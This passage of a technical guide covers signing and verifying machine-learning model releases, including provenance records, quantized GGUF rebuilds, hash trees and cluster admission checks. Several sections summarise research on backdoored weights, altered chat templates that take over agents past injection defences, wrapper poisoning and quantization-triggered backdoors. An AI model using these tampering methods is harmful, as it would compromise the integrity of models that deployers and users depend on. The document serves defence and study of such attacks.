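This depends on the receiving registry. Attested Delivery's *Attestations That Survive Promotion* cites a report that, as of 6 March 2026, Amazon ECR rejected referrers sent this way. Users could avoid the error by dropping `-r`, but that left the signatures behind. Attested Delivery prefers `cosign copy`, which is a poor choice for a new system because Sigstore deprecated the command in Cosign 3.0.5, according to the release notes in GitLab's *chore(deps): update dependency sigstore/cosign to v3*, and plans to remove deprecated features in version 4.

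The company can reverse the loss by copying the referrers later, as long as the test registry still has them. The signatures will still verify because the digest is the same in both registries. The company should run `cosign verify` against the production registry after each copy and delete nothing from the test registry until that succeeds.

### Build provenance for a serving image and a training run

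A signature on the serving image identifies who approved it but not how they made it. SLSA defines a standard attestation for that. The build platform, not the developer, should write it. For the serving image, the main parts would be:

```
"subject": [ { "name": "serve", "digest": { "sha256": "5d0e…" } } ],
"predicate": {
  "buildDefinition": {
    "buildType": "container build, version 1",
    "externalParameters": { "repository": "git.example/company/serve",
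                            "ref": "refs/tags/v1.0" },
    "resolvedDependencies": [ source commit, base image, … ]
  },
  "runDetails": { "builder": { "id": "builder.example/hosted" } }
}
```

SLSA's build levels indicate how far a customer can rely on this record. Level 1 requires the record to exist. Level 2 protects the image and the record against tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires the platform to keep outsiders from interfering with a build or stealing the key that signs the record. No level protects against a malicious insider who runs the platform.

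The customer first checks that a trusted platform signed the record and that the digest matches. It then has to compare the record's contents with what it expected. Suppose an attacker copies the company's source code, adds a backdoor and builds the result on the same public platform. The signature and the builder are genuine, and only the `repository` field shows that the code didn't come from the company's repository. A customer that doesn't check this field would accept the image.

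A publisher can use the same format for a training run, but the record is harder to rely on.

| Part of the record | Serving image | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One image digest | The digests of four weight files |
| Settings | Source repository and version | The same, plus the training configuration |
| Dependencies | Base image and software packages | The same, plus datasets and any starting weights |
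| Builder | Often a hosted service with a fresh machine for each build | Often the publisher's own cluster, for days or weeks |
| Repeating the process | Usually cheap | Expensive, and the weights may not match bit for bit |

The largest difference is in the dependencies. SLSA requires only a best effort at listing them, even at level 3. If the record for a serving image omits a package, a scanner can find the package in the finished image. Nobody can recover a full list of training data from finished weights, so a dataset missing from the record can go unnoticed. A listed dataset's digest identifies the data but doesn't show what it contains or whether the publisher had permission to use it.

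The builder is also a problem because level 3 does not allow outside changes that the record omits, and engineers may restart a long run from a saved checkpoint or change its settings partway through. A publisher could treat each stretch between checkpoints as a separate build, with the previous checkpoint as a dependency. Even without that, recording the code version, configuration and dataset digests is worthwhile because it commits the publisher to an account of the run that investigators can compare with its logs.

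### Weights that the container downloads at start-up

SLSA's record lists what the build used, so it doesn't cover anything the container fetches later. Many serving images contain no weights and download them when they start. Qi and colleagues write that companies often use improvised scripts for this. The start-up command might be:

```
serve --model publisher/example-8b
```

The signature on the image covers the model's name in this command but not the files downloaded from the hub. Suppose an intruder alters the chat template on the hub, and the company's cluster then starts two more servers from the signed image `5d0e` to handle rising traffic. Cosign accepts the image, and both servers download the altered template, while the servers that started earlier still use the good one. The company's records show the same image digest for all of them, so nobody could tell from those records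 that the servers use different templates.

The company could request a fixed revision of the model instead of the newest one. This prevents accidental changes, but the company still relies on the hub to send the right files. A better start-up script downloads the release into an empty folder, runs `model_signing verify` with the publisher's expected identity, and starts the server only if the check succeeds. Because the script is in the signed image, an intruder can't edit it without changing the digest. But anyone who can edit the deployment file can replace the start-up command and skip the script.

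Mounting the model artifact by digest is simpler, since the container software checks each layer against the manifest as it downloads the layer. The company can then block the server's outgoing connections, which also stops an altered configuration file from making the loader fetch files from elsewhere. But the company still has to verify the artifact's signature before pinning its digest. According to Kubernetes' proposal, existing programs that check images may need an update to detect one mounted as a folder. Before relying on such a program, the company should test that the cluster blocks a server with an unsigned model from starting.

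## Checking individual parts of a model

The publisher's signature covers the nine files of the example release, and the company's own signature covers the serving image. A running application often uses other components too, such as an adapter from another publisher, code from another repository or documents that nobody has signed. Some publishers sign only the weights, so a signature check won't detect changes to the smaller files.

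### What a change to each part does

An attacker who edits the weight files needs to alter only a few tensors, the named arrays of numbers that make up a model. *BadEngram* (2026) describes an attack on models with a built-in memory table. In a Qwen model, the attack changed six of the tensors that feed the table's contents into the rest of the model. It left the table unchanged, so checking only the table would have missed the attack, but checking the whole model against a signed manifest detected it.

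The tokenizer is easier to alter because, as NVIDIA points out, it is a plain text file. Somebody could edit it even after its signature is checked. For example, a script in the start-up folder of Jupyter, a program for interactive coding, could change the tokenizer whenever a user opens a new notebook.

The file format determines whether a signature on the weights also covers the tokenizer. The example release uses safetensors, a format that holds tensors and their labels, so the tokenizer is a separate file. GGUF, a format for running compressed models, packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file with one digest. Divyanshu notes that the same tampering works in both formats.

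A changed chat template can take over an AI agent as well as distort answers. Fogel and colleagues tested their altered templates in 3,868 episodes across two agent benchmarks, and the attack got past every defence against injected instructions in the benchmarks. Filters on user input can't catch the added text because the template inserts it separately. In April 2026 Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a hub to review them all and publish the digests of the ones it approves.

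*A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* examines configuration files and reports thousands of suspicious repositories and files on Hugging Face. Its scanner uses a language model to read each configuration together with the code that will use it, since a setting is dangerous only if the code acts on it. A signature on the release covers the configuration file but not the contents of any other repository the file names.

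Custom code has the same gap. Some publishers supply Python files that define a new type of model, and Hugging Face's Transformers library runs them if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The configuration specifies which code to load and can point to a different repository. The company should copy that code into the model folder, review it and sign the result.

An adapter usually comes from someone other than the model's publisher, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover it. The adapter's own signature doesn't establish exactly which base model it belongs with, because the adapter's configuration typically gives the base model's name but not its digest. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) argue in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that a check should cover the adapter, the base model and the link between them. The company can create that link with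 an attestation that lists the adapter's digest and the base model's root digest.

Retrieval data consists of documents that an application looks up and adds to the prompt. Someone who edits a document can change the answers without touching the model. The search index needs protection too, since it determines which documents the model receives. OpenSSF says its signature format can cover datasets, while Google (2025) listed datasets as a future extension of model signing. Signing retrieval data is difficult in practice because a company may add documents every day, and each addition makes the last signed list out of date.

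### Signing only the weights or the image

In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng tested what happens when a company verifies the model but not the files around it. Applications usually put a wrapper around a model, a program that builds the prompt and formats the answer. The wrapper reads its settings from a metadata file. The researchers left the model unchanged but altered the wrapper and the metadata file so that together they changed the answer after the model had produced it.

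The researchers made a harmless change, such as adding a banner, but an attacker could use the same method to reword a disclaimer or reorder recommendations. They also uploaded a demonstration to Hugging Face and GitHub, and neither site's automated checks flagged it.

They ran the attack with fifteen models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and GPT. The table gives the range across the models.

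| Defence | Share of cases in which the altered output still got through |
|---|---|
| None | 90–100% |
| Scanning the metadata | 71–80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 69–78% |
| Filtering prompts and outputs | 66–76% |
| Signing only weights, images or packages | 73–82% |

The drop in the last row is hard to attribute to partial signing, because a signature check on unchanged weights passes and cannot stop the wrapper. Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100% to the way applications format, parse and filter the output. A company should assume that signing only the weights gives no protection against this attack.

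The researchers argue that signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack "by construction". They base this on how signatures work and did not measure it. The argument holds if the files were clean when somebody signed them and the company accepts only that signer.

The model's publisher usually can't provide this signature, because it didn't write the company's wrapper. The company has to review the wrapper and its settings, then sign a list that includes them and the model's root digest. `model_signing` will do this if the company puts everything into one folder.

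Arif and colleagues propose a filter for wrappers that staff edit after release. It hashes the wrapper at each request, compares the hash with a trusted digest and logs it. In their test, the filter blocked the attack and added less than 0.5% to the response time. However, it treats different amounts of white space as equal. In Python, indentation determines which lines an `if` statement controls, so two wrappers that behave differently could have the same digest. Hashing the exact bytes would be safer.

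### Checking only the files in use

Some hubs offer the same model in several formats. Suppose the publisher of the example release also supplies the weights as four 4 GB pickle files, for users with older software. The manifest then has 13 entries and covers 32 GB. The company loads only the safetensors version, so hashing the pickle files as well would double the work for no benefit.

CoSAI gives this as a reason to list a separate digest for each file. The company can verify the signature on the manifest and then compare only the nine entries it needs. But CoSAI also says that a signature is valid only if all components match, and `model_signing` follows this stricter rule, so it rejects a folder with a missing file.

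A company that wants a partial check therefore needs a short program of its own:

1. Check the signature on the manifest against the publisher's expected identity.
2. List every file that the loading software will open, including the small ones.
3. Hash those files and compare them with the manifest. Stop if one differs or has no entry.
4. Copy the files that passed into an empty folder that nobody else can write to, and load the model from there.

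The publisher could make this unnecessary by putting each format in its own folder, with copies of the five small files, and signing each folder separately. The extra copies take up almost no space.

A partial check is risky because the loading software may open a file that the company didn't expect. Suppose another publisher keeps its chat template inside the tokenizer's configuration file, and an attacker adds a separate `chat_template.jinja`. Transformers gives the separate file priority. A program that checks only the files listed in the manifest would report success, and the model would run with the attacker's template.

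Loading software that accepts pickle may also fall back to the unchecked pickle files, and run any code inside them, if the safetensors files disappear after the check. The empty folder in step 4 prevents both problems, provided the company also blocks the loader from downloading missing files.

IBM's command for its Granite models reasonably skips Git's own files, but skipping the tokenizer or template would defeat the purpose of the check.

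### Hash trees

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a method that uses a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, to answer questions about training data. A hash tree also lets someone check one piece of a model against a single signed digest. Suppose the publisher divides the example's 16 GB of weights into sixteen 1 GB pieces and hashes each one. It then combines the 16 digests in pairs, repeating until only one digest, the root, is left, and signs the root.

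A server that has downloaded only piece 6 can check it without the other 15 GB. It hashes the piece and combines the result with four sibling digests, which the hub supplies:

| Step | Sibling digest from the hub | The combined digest covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Piece 5 | Pieces 5–6 |
| 2 | Pieces 7–8 | Pieces 5–8 |
| 3 | Pieces 1–4 | Pieces 1–8 |
| 4 | Pieces 9–16 | Pieces 1–16 (the root) |

If the final digest equals the signed root, piece 6 is genuine. The proof consists of four 32-byte SHA-256 digests, so it takes up 128 bytes. The verifier doesn't have to trust the hub, because a false sibling digest would produce a different root.

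The software should label its inputs before hashing them, for example with "leaf:" for data and "node:" for a pair of digests. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) uses such labels so that an attacker can't pass off a pair of digests as a piece of data.

A tree saves little for sixteen pieces, because a plain signed list of all their digests takes up only 512 bytes. `model_signing` can already produce such a list for 1 GB pieces. A tree becomes worthwhile when the pieces are small and numerous. Split into blocks of 8,192 bytes, the example's weights have 1,953,125 digests, and a plain list would take up 62.5 MB. With a tree, a proof for one block needs only 21 sibling digests, or 672 bytes.

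A hash tree works well for retrieval data. With a million documents, the application can check each one as it looks it up, using 20 sibling digests (640 bytes), without first hashing the whole collection. When somebody edits a document, the company recalculates only the digests between that document and the root, then signs the new root.

### When finer checks pay off

For a small model, one digest per file is enough. Finer digests are useful in three situations.

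Operators often split a large model across several machines, each with some of the layers. If each tensor has its own digest, a machine can check the tensors it holds without downloading the rest. Repacking the model from four 4 GB files into eight 2 GB files changes every file's digest but leaves the tensor digests the same.

A server downloading a large model can hash each piece as it arrives. If one 1 GB piece of a 4 GB file is damaged, the server downloads only that piece again. CoSAI suggests hashing portions of files for extremely large models.

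A single digest of a 4 GB file can show that the file changed, but not which part. Ali and Cassioli instead hash each tensor separately, together with its name, data type and shape. They tested this by changing one byte at a time in models with 5, 20 and 80 tensors, with eight trials for each, and their software identified the right tensor every time. With a hash tree over 1 MB chunks, an average of 40.5 of the 80 tensors remained possible locations of the change.

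Building the tensor tree took 3.3 to 5.7 times as long as building the chunk tree, but it never took more than 17 milliseconds. The models were all smaller than 2 MB, so the test provides little evidence of how long a 16 GB model would take. Finding the altered tensor also requires the original digests, which the prototype gets by downloading an authentic copy of the whole model. A publisher could make that download unnecessary by supplying the list of digests.

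Ali and Cassioli concede that a signed plain list would locate a single change as well as their tree does. A model of the example's size typically has a few hundred tensors, so the list would be about 10 KB. They record the tree's root on a public blockchain, but users still have to learn the owner's address from a trusted source, as they would a public key. The publisher of the example release can sign a list of tensor digests instead of using the tree and the blockchain. It should also keep the whole-file digests, because a safetensors file can hold free-text notes that tensor digests don't cover.

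### Hashing on a graphics processor

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), but signing tools normally hash files on the main processor. This leaves a gap in which someone could alter the files after the check and before the GPU receives them. Two papers from October 2025 describe hashing files on the GPU instead, to save time and to narrow this gap.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, load the model into GPU memory and hash it there. Thousands of threads each hash a block of 8,192 bytes, and a hash tree combines the results. The tensors lie scattered around the memory, so the researchers tried three methods:

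- Copying all the tensors into one continuous block first is simple but doubles the memory needed. For GPT2-XL, their largest model, it took an extra 8.6 GB.
- Hashing each layer separately gives a digest for each layer, but is usually the slowest.
- Hashing the tensors in place, with a table of their addresses, was usually the fastest. It took only 54 MB extra for GPT2-XL.

The tests covered five models, from ResNet152, an image model with 60 million parameters, to GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion. The main machine had an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU and a 64-core AMD processor.

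| Test | Speed compared with hashing on the main processor |
|---|---|
| In place, all three standard hash functions, RTX A6000 | 11 to 269 times as fast |
| SHA-256 only, all three methods, RTX A6000 | 1.1 to 30 times as fast |
| SHA-256, in place, GPT2-XL on an NVIDIA A100 | 52.4 times as fast |

The 269-fold figure is for SHA3, a newer hash function. The GPU's advantage is smaller for SHA-256, the usual choice for model signing, because CPUs have special instructions for it. The figure also compares the GPU with a program that hashes the model as one long stream. A GPU would gain less over a server that splits the files among many processors, as the large machine in Sigstore's benchmark did.

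Gan and Ghodsi confirmed that four types of NVIDIA GPU gave identical digests, but Sentry doesn't support other manufacturers' GPUs. Sentry hashes tensors rather than files, so its digests don't match those in an ordinary OMS manifest, and the publisher would have to sign Sentry's digests too. The tokenizer, template and configuration still need a separate check.

Sentry can also sign on the GPU, which takes about 9 milliseconds but requires copying the private key into GPU memory. A publisher with a hardware security module should compute the digest on the GPU and sign it in the module.

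For datasets, Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds up the digests of all the items. The order doesn't matter, so the software can check training data that it has shuffled. When an item is replaced, the owner can update the hash by subtracting the old digest and adding the new one. With image data in batches of 32, checking took 13% of the data-processing time on the GPU and 41% on the CPU. But the total is complete only after the software has read every item, and by then the model has already trained on any altered ones. A lattice hash also can't prove that a single document is genuine, so a hash tree suits retrieval data better.

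Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs designed a similar system for Intel GPUs. It computes SHA-256 or SHA-384 hashes and combines them in a hash tree. If a model is too big for the GPU's memory, the system loads and hashes one chunk at a time, freeing the memory after each. They want to connect this to Intel's protected hardware so that the processor can attest to the check itself. This requires a secure link between the processor and the GPU, which they list as a future capability.

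They report that checking a typical 100 GB model takes seconds instead of minutes, but give no breakdown by model or GPU like the one for Sentry. They also promise less than a millisecond per gigabyte. This can apply only to data already in GPU memory, because by their own figures the connection between main memory and the GPU carries 32 GB per second, so moving 100 GB takes at least three seconds.

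Their sample code for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, reads the model file to hash it, then opens the file again to load the model, so an attacker could still replace the file between the two reads. The loader should use the bytes it has just hashed, as Sentry does by hashing the model where it will run.

A later paper, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (March 2026), describes a system that saves intermediate results during fine-tuning and hashes them so that nobody can alter the record afterward. The GPU hashes fixed-size chunks in parallel, and the CPU then hashes all the chunk digests together in one step. This is simpler than a hash tree, but proving that a single chunk belongs to the record would require the digests of all the others.

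The table lists who should sign each part of an application like the example company's, and when the company should check it.

| Component | Who signs it | How the company checks it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Publisher | File digests in the signed manifest, or piece or tensor digests for a split model | After download and just before loading |
| Tokenizer | Publisher | File digest, or the whole file's digest for GGUF | After download, after each container build and before loading |
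| Chat template | Publisher | File digest; for a GGUF file from someone else, comparison of the template inside with the publisher's | After download and before loading |
| Configuration | Publisher | File digest, and a search for links to other repositories | Before the first load and after each update |
| Custom code | Its author, then the company after a review | Digests of the reviewed files | Before each run |
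| Adapter | Its publisher; the company signs the pairing | Digests of the adapter and the base model | Whenever the company combines them |
| Retrieval data | Company | Signed root for the documents, and a digest of the search index | After each update, and at each lookup if the company uses a tree |
| Wrapper and its settings | Company | Digests of the exact bytes | At start-up, and at each request if staff can edit the files |

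## Signing quantized and fine-tuned versions

The example release's weights alone need 16 GB of memory, more than many laptops and graphics cards have. Many users therefore run a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A common 4-bit format reduces the release to a single GGUF file of about 5 GB. The publisher signed the original nine files, and none of their digests matches the new file.

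Someone other than the original publisher often makes the quantized version. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, is the third-largest source of derived models, according to a 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. The original publisher's signature covers only the original files, so a user who downloads such a build can't use it to verify the files they run.

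### What the converter's signature shows

The person who made the 5 GB file (the converter) can sign it too. The signature shows who released the file, but a converter who put a backdoor in the weights could also sign it. The converter could add a signed statement that the file came from the publisher's release, but users would still have to trust the converter that this is true.

To confirm the statement, someone has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this works only if two honest conversions of the same weights produce the same bytes. If they can differ, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

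A publisher can avoid the problem by making the quantized versions itself and signing them with the rest of the release. IBM's *gguf* repository, for example, contains an automated process that converts the company's Granite models to GGUF and quantizes them. But not every publisher will want to maintain all the extra files. One popular converter offers 23 quantized versions of a single small Qwen model.

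### The October 2026 study of GGUF files

Liu and Tsai measured how many published files an outsider could rebuild from the information that came with them. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. The researchers examined one file from each and looked for four things:

- the full-precision weights that the converter started from
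- the name and version of the quantization program
- the calibration file, if the converter used one, which records how much each weight matters when the model reads sample text
- the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type used to build the program

None of the 198 repositories had all four. An outsider could get both the full-precision weights and the calibration data for 148 of them, and 111 of those included the weights in the repository itself. Only 19 model cards named the release of llama.cpp, the open-source program that did the quantizing, and none named the compiler or the processor type.

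The result was zero partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed that check on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai stress that the files are under-documented rather than impossible to reproduce. They found that a verifier willing to guess the environment could rebuild at least three of the 198.

### Rebuilding eight files

The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by the publisher bartowski. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and three sizes of Qwen3.5, each in a 4-bit and an 8-bit version. The cards listed the llama.cpp release, and the repositories included the full-precision weights and calibration files. Because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's local path into the finished file, the researchers compared digests of individual tensors rather than whole files.

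| Information used | Exact matches on x86 | Exact matches on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| What the card and repository provided | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Plus the format of each tensor | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Plus one compiler setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The cards gave only the name of a preset, such as `Q4_K_M`, and not the format of each tensor. For the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski had departed from the preset, keeping some tensors at 32 bits and storing others at 5, 6 or 8. A verifier can read these choices from the header of the published file, but running llama.cpp with the named preset doesn't reproduce them. When the researchers also tried all 23 versions of the smallest model on x86, none matched with the preset alone, but all matched once they supplied the tensor formats.

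None of the six configurations the researchers tried produced a matching 4-bit version of the 7B model. The older llama.cpp release used for that version adapts its quantization code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. On arm64, two 8-bit files also differed in one tensor each. The two processor types store blocks of zeros as different bytes, although both decode to the same values.

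All four repositories came from one publisher, who discloses more than most, so a verifier would probably find a lower rate than seven out of eight across the hub.

### The compiler setting that makes the outputs agree

The compiler setting controls how a program calculates a × b + c. Some processors can do this in one step and round only the final result, while others round the product before adding. With three significant digits, rounding 1.23 × 4.56 before subtracting 5.60 gives 0.01, but rounding only at the end gives 0.0088.

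When quantizing a model, llama.cpp searches each small block of weights for a scale that keeps the rounding error low. A tiny difference in the arithmetic can change which scale it chooses, which also changes the 4-bit numbers in the block.

Liu and Tsai quantized the same weights into four formats on an Apple M4 and an x86 Linux machine. With the default settings, only the 8-bit format gave the same file on both. With `-ffp-contract=off`, which stops the compiler from merging a multiplication and an addition into one operation, all four matched. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose only from 10.744 to 10.750 with the flag, too little to distinguish from chance. A proposal to make the flag the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

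### Calibration data that nobody could recompute

The trial used bartowski's own calibration files. The researchers also tried to recreate the smallest model's file from the same weights, sample text and llama.cpp release. The new file had the right structure, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original values. The typical difference was about 0.0055%, and the compiler setting didn't remove it.

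This small difference still matters for an exact match. When the researchers quantized the model with their own calibration file, 141 of its 335 tensors changed. Naming the sample text isn't enough, so a converter has to publish the calibration file.

### Why a close match isn't enough

A verifier that rejects only large differences can miss tampering that an exact comparison would catch. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could hide about two million small edits in a 1.5-billion-parameter model without exceeding the differences they had measured between honest builds. They also made targeted edits to a single row of the embedding table, which holds the numbers that represent each token. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and no edit was large enough to trigger their checks.

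Even an exact match can't show that the original was safe. Other researchers have prepared weights that behave normally at full precision and maliciously after quantization. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites a success rate of 88.7% for such an attack. Correctly rebuilding the quantized file from those weights would reproduce the malicious version exactly. The company should therefore test the 4-bit version it plans to run, because good test results for the 16-bit original may not apply to it.

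### A signed derivation record

Liu and Tsai recommend that the converter sign a record of everything that went into the file. For the example release, with invented digests, it could contain:

| Part of the record | Entry | Why a rebuilder needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | Publisher's identity and root digest `35ad…` | To start from the files the publisher signed |
| Full-precision GGUF | Digest `6b20…` and the conversion program's release | To check the change of format separately |
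| Recipe | `Q4_K_M`, with the format of each tensor | The preset's name may not describe the file |
| Calibration file | Digest `d3f7…` and a download address | A recomputed file gives different weights |
| Environment | llama.cpp b10448, GCC and its version, x86-64, `-ffp-contract=off` | Honest builds can differ |
| Other components | Digests of the tokenizer and chat template | The GGUF file contains both |
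| Finished file | Digest `f48a…` and a digest for each tensor | To compare with the rebuilt file |

An independent rebuilder would use the record as follows:

1. Verify the converter's signature on the record and the publisher's signature on the original release, and check that the release's root digest is `35ad…`.
2. Convert the release to a full-precision GGUF file and compare its digest with `6b20…`. Liu and Tsai reproduced this step exactly for one model. A newer conversion program gave the same weights but different metadata, so its release matters too.
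3. Download the calibration file and check its digest.
4. Build llama.cpp with the recorded settings and quantize the file using the recorded format for each tensor.
5. Compare every tensor with the published file, then compare the metadata, ignoring only the local path of the calibration file. Stopping after the tensors would leave the chat template unchecked.
6. Sign a statement that the files match or differ, and post it to a public log.

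Other users can then rely on the posted result instead of repeating the work. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a bad file, if users look for its report. A company that rebuilds the file itself no longer needs the converter's copy, so the record mostly helps people who can't or won't do the conversion.

Much of what this requires already exists. The ggufpacker tool records the inputs for the files it packs and checks on several machines that those files can be rebuilt exactly. SLSA's provenance format can record the calibration file and build settings, but Liu and Tsai found no signing or attestation standard that requires both. Converters would first have to agree on which fields to record.

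### Checking a random sample

A verifier could check random pieces of the file instead of rebuilding the whole file. The 4-bit format stores weights in groups of 256, so the example's 8 billion weights form 31.25 million pieces. The converter would first sign the root of a hash tree over the pieces, and the verifier would then choose which ones to check. If the converter knew the choice in advance, it could tamper with only the other pieces.

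Suppose the converter altered 1% of the pieces. One random check misses the change with probability 0.99, and *k* checks all miss it with probability 0.99^*k*. To find at least one altered piece with 95% probability, the verifier needs 0.99^*k* to be no more than 0.05:

*k* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The verifier therefore needs 299 checks. The number rises quickly when the converter alters fewer pieces:

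| Altered pieces | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 312,500 (1%) | 299 |
| 3,125 (0.01%) | About 30,000 |
| 100 | About 922,000 |
| 16 | About 5.3 million |
| 1 | About 29.7 million |

If each row of a model's embedding table contains 4,096 numbers, one row fills sixteen pieces. Detecting an attack like the "hot" example could therefore require checking about 17% of the file. Random checks work well against a converter who started from the wrong model, but poorly against one who planted a few careful edits.

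They may not save much downloading either. The verifier needs the original weights for each piece and has to confirm that the publisher signed them. If the publisher signed only one digest per 4 GB file, the verifier has to download the whole file to check it. A signed hash tree over the original weights would avoid this.

### Other ways to link a version to its original

CoSAI recommends signature chaining, the second of its three levels of maturity for model signing. Whoever fine-tunes, distils or quantizes a model signs the new version and links it to the signed original. This is easy to add to an existing release process, but it relies on each person in the chain telling the truth. CoSAI expects gaps where earlier models lack detailed attestations and says companies need a way to verify whatever part of the chain exists. Because so few models are signed, many chains will contain only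 one signature.

Protected hardware can attest to a conversion, as it can to a test score on a model card, which provides evidence beyond the converter's word. Liu and Tsai would use this where an exact rebuild isn't possible, as may be the case for quantization methods that run on GPUs.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends this idea to the whole life of a model. Software running alongside each processing job hashes its input and output files, and the hardware signs a record of the job. The record includes the hash of each input's own record, so a verifier can trace a model back through earlier jobs. A public log built on Sigstore's Rekor stores the records.

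The Intel Labs team tested Atlas by fine-tuning two kinds of model, BERT and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, though the researchers call their performance tests preliminary. Atlas relies on the log's operator being honest. Its protection is also weaker on graphics processors, where support for signed hardware statements was still incomplete. This is a serious gap because most large models are trained on those processors.

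Sharif's proposal also links every stage, from the training data through quantization to each answer the model gives. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. The "Standards Track" label in its header is only the status Sharif hopes for. Such drafts expire after six months at most, and the IETF says to cite them only as "work in progress". The first version, from March 2026, expired on 2 October, and a second appeared in August. A company that follows the draft shouldn't describe its records as following an IETF standard.

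The March version's quantization record lists the digests of the original and quantized weights, the method, and the program's name and digest. It doesn't require the calibration file or the compiler settings. For each layer, it gives the largest and average squared errors that quantization introduced, so that verifiers can reject unusually high ones. Liu and Tsai's targeted edits show how an attacker could stay below such limits. The draft's instructions for checking a full chain also skip the quantization record, going straight from the deployed model to the original weights.

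| Method | What the user has to trust | Does it work for fine-tunes? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature chain | The honesty of everyone who signed a link | Yes |
| Derivation record and exact rebuild | The rebuilder, or nobody if the user does the rebuild | Rarely |
| Hardware statement, including Atlas | The manufacturer and whoever approved the program; for Atlas, also the log's operator | Yes, but support for graphics processors is incomplete |
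| Sharif's draft | The signers, and error limits that a careful attacker can evade | The error limits are only for quantization |

### Fine-tunes

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, for example to make it better at answering medical questions. Rebuilding the fine-tuned model exactly would require the same training data, which is often private, in the same order. It might also require the same type of graphics processor, because different types can add numbers in different orders and round differently. Repeating the training can also be expensive.

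A fine-tuner can still sign the same kind of provenance record as for a full training run, with the original model's root digest among the dependencies. Outsiders can't confirm that the recorded process produced the weights, but they can check parts of the account:

- The original's root digest should match a release that its publisher signed.
- The tokenizer and chat template should match the publisher's signed copies, unless the fine-tuner explains why they changed.
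- If the fine-tuner says that some layers stayed frozen during training, the tensors in those layers should be identical to the original's.

When a fine-tuner publishes an adapter separately, a company using the model can verify the original weights against their publisher's signature and has to trust the fine-tuner only for the adapter. If the fine-tuner merges the adapter into the weights and publishes only the merged model, that signature no longer covers the changed files. Someone with the original weights and the adapter could repeat the merge, but to get the same bytes they would need to know which software and number format the fine-tuner used.

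Many models are both fine-tuned and quantized. Suppose a hospital downloads a 4-bit version of a medical fine-tune of the example release. A rebuild can show that the converter quantized the fine-tuner's weights faithfully, but the hospital still depends on the fine-tuner for everything that happened before quantization. It should treat the fine-tuner as a new publisher and test the model accordingly.

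### Merges

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for example by adding 60% of each weight in one model to 40% of the corresponding weight in another. Merging involves no training, so in principle somebody could repeat the calculation. The record would need the digests of all the parent models, the proportions, the merging method, the software version, the number format and, if the method discards weights at random, the random seed.

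A merged model can't be rebuilt exactly if one of its parents is private or no longer available. Parents can also be merges themselves, so a full check may require several earlier rebuilds. If a parent is a fine-tune, repeating the merge doesn't confirm how that parent was made.

Records of parentage are still useful when someone discovers a flaw. By December 2026, there were more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. If a backdoor turned up in one widely used model, investigators could use its digest to find every version whose signed record listed it as a parent. They would still have to search separately for versions that had no record or whose record omitted that parent.

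## Enforcing verification before a model runs

A signature protects the example company only if a failed check stops the model from running. That check can happen at four points.

| Checkpoint | What the check can cover | What can still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to a hub | The publisher's signature on the nine files | The hub's copy, if an intruder gets in, and the choice of version it serves |
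| Import into the company registry | The publisher's signature, scans, tests and the licence | Tags, and anything that registry administrators or conversion jobs can replace |
| Admission to the cluster | Signatures and attestations for the digests in the deployment file | Files the container downloads later or reads from a shared disk |
| Loading into memory | The exact bytes the server will use | Only the memory itself, which whoever controls the machine can alter |

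In the Kaggle prototype that OpenSSF describes, the hub verifies each signature and displays the result, and users can repeat the check in a notebook on the hub. The notebook doesn't check the copy that a company downloads, and an intruder who controlled the hub could control the notebook too.

*Verified Builds* goes too far in arguing that a check in the pipeline that produced an artifact "proves nothing" and that the check therefore belongs at admission, because admission leaves no time for thorough checks. Kubernetes gives an outside program at most 30 seconds to approve a pod (one or more containers that start together), while a small server needs over two minutes just to hash the example's 16 GB. The company should do the slow checks at import and sign the result. At admission, it then only has to confirm that the cluster is about to run what the import job approved.

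Even on the server, there can be a gap between checking a file and using it. If a start-up script hashes the chat template on a shared disk and the server opens the file a minute later, anyone who can write to the disk can replace the file in between. Mounting the model read-only by digest closes most of this gap. Otherwise, the server should read the file once and hash those bytes before using them.

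### A policy for the example release

In plain words, the company's policy for its `models` namespace (a named section of the cluster) could be:

- Every pod mounts a model from the company's registry, by digest.
- The company's import workflow signed both the model and the serving image, using a GitHub Actions login.
- The same workflow signed an AI-BOM that lists an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence.
- It also signed an import record showing that the publisher's signature passed and that the weights are in safetensors format.

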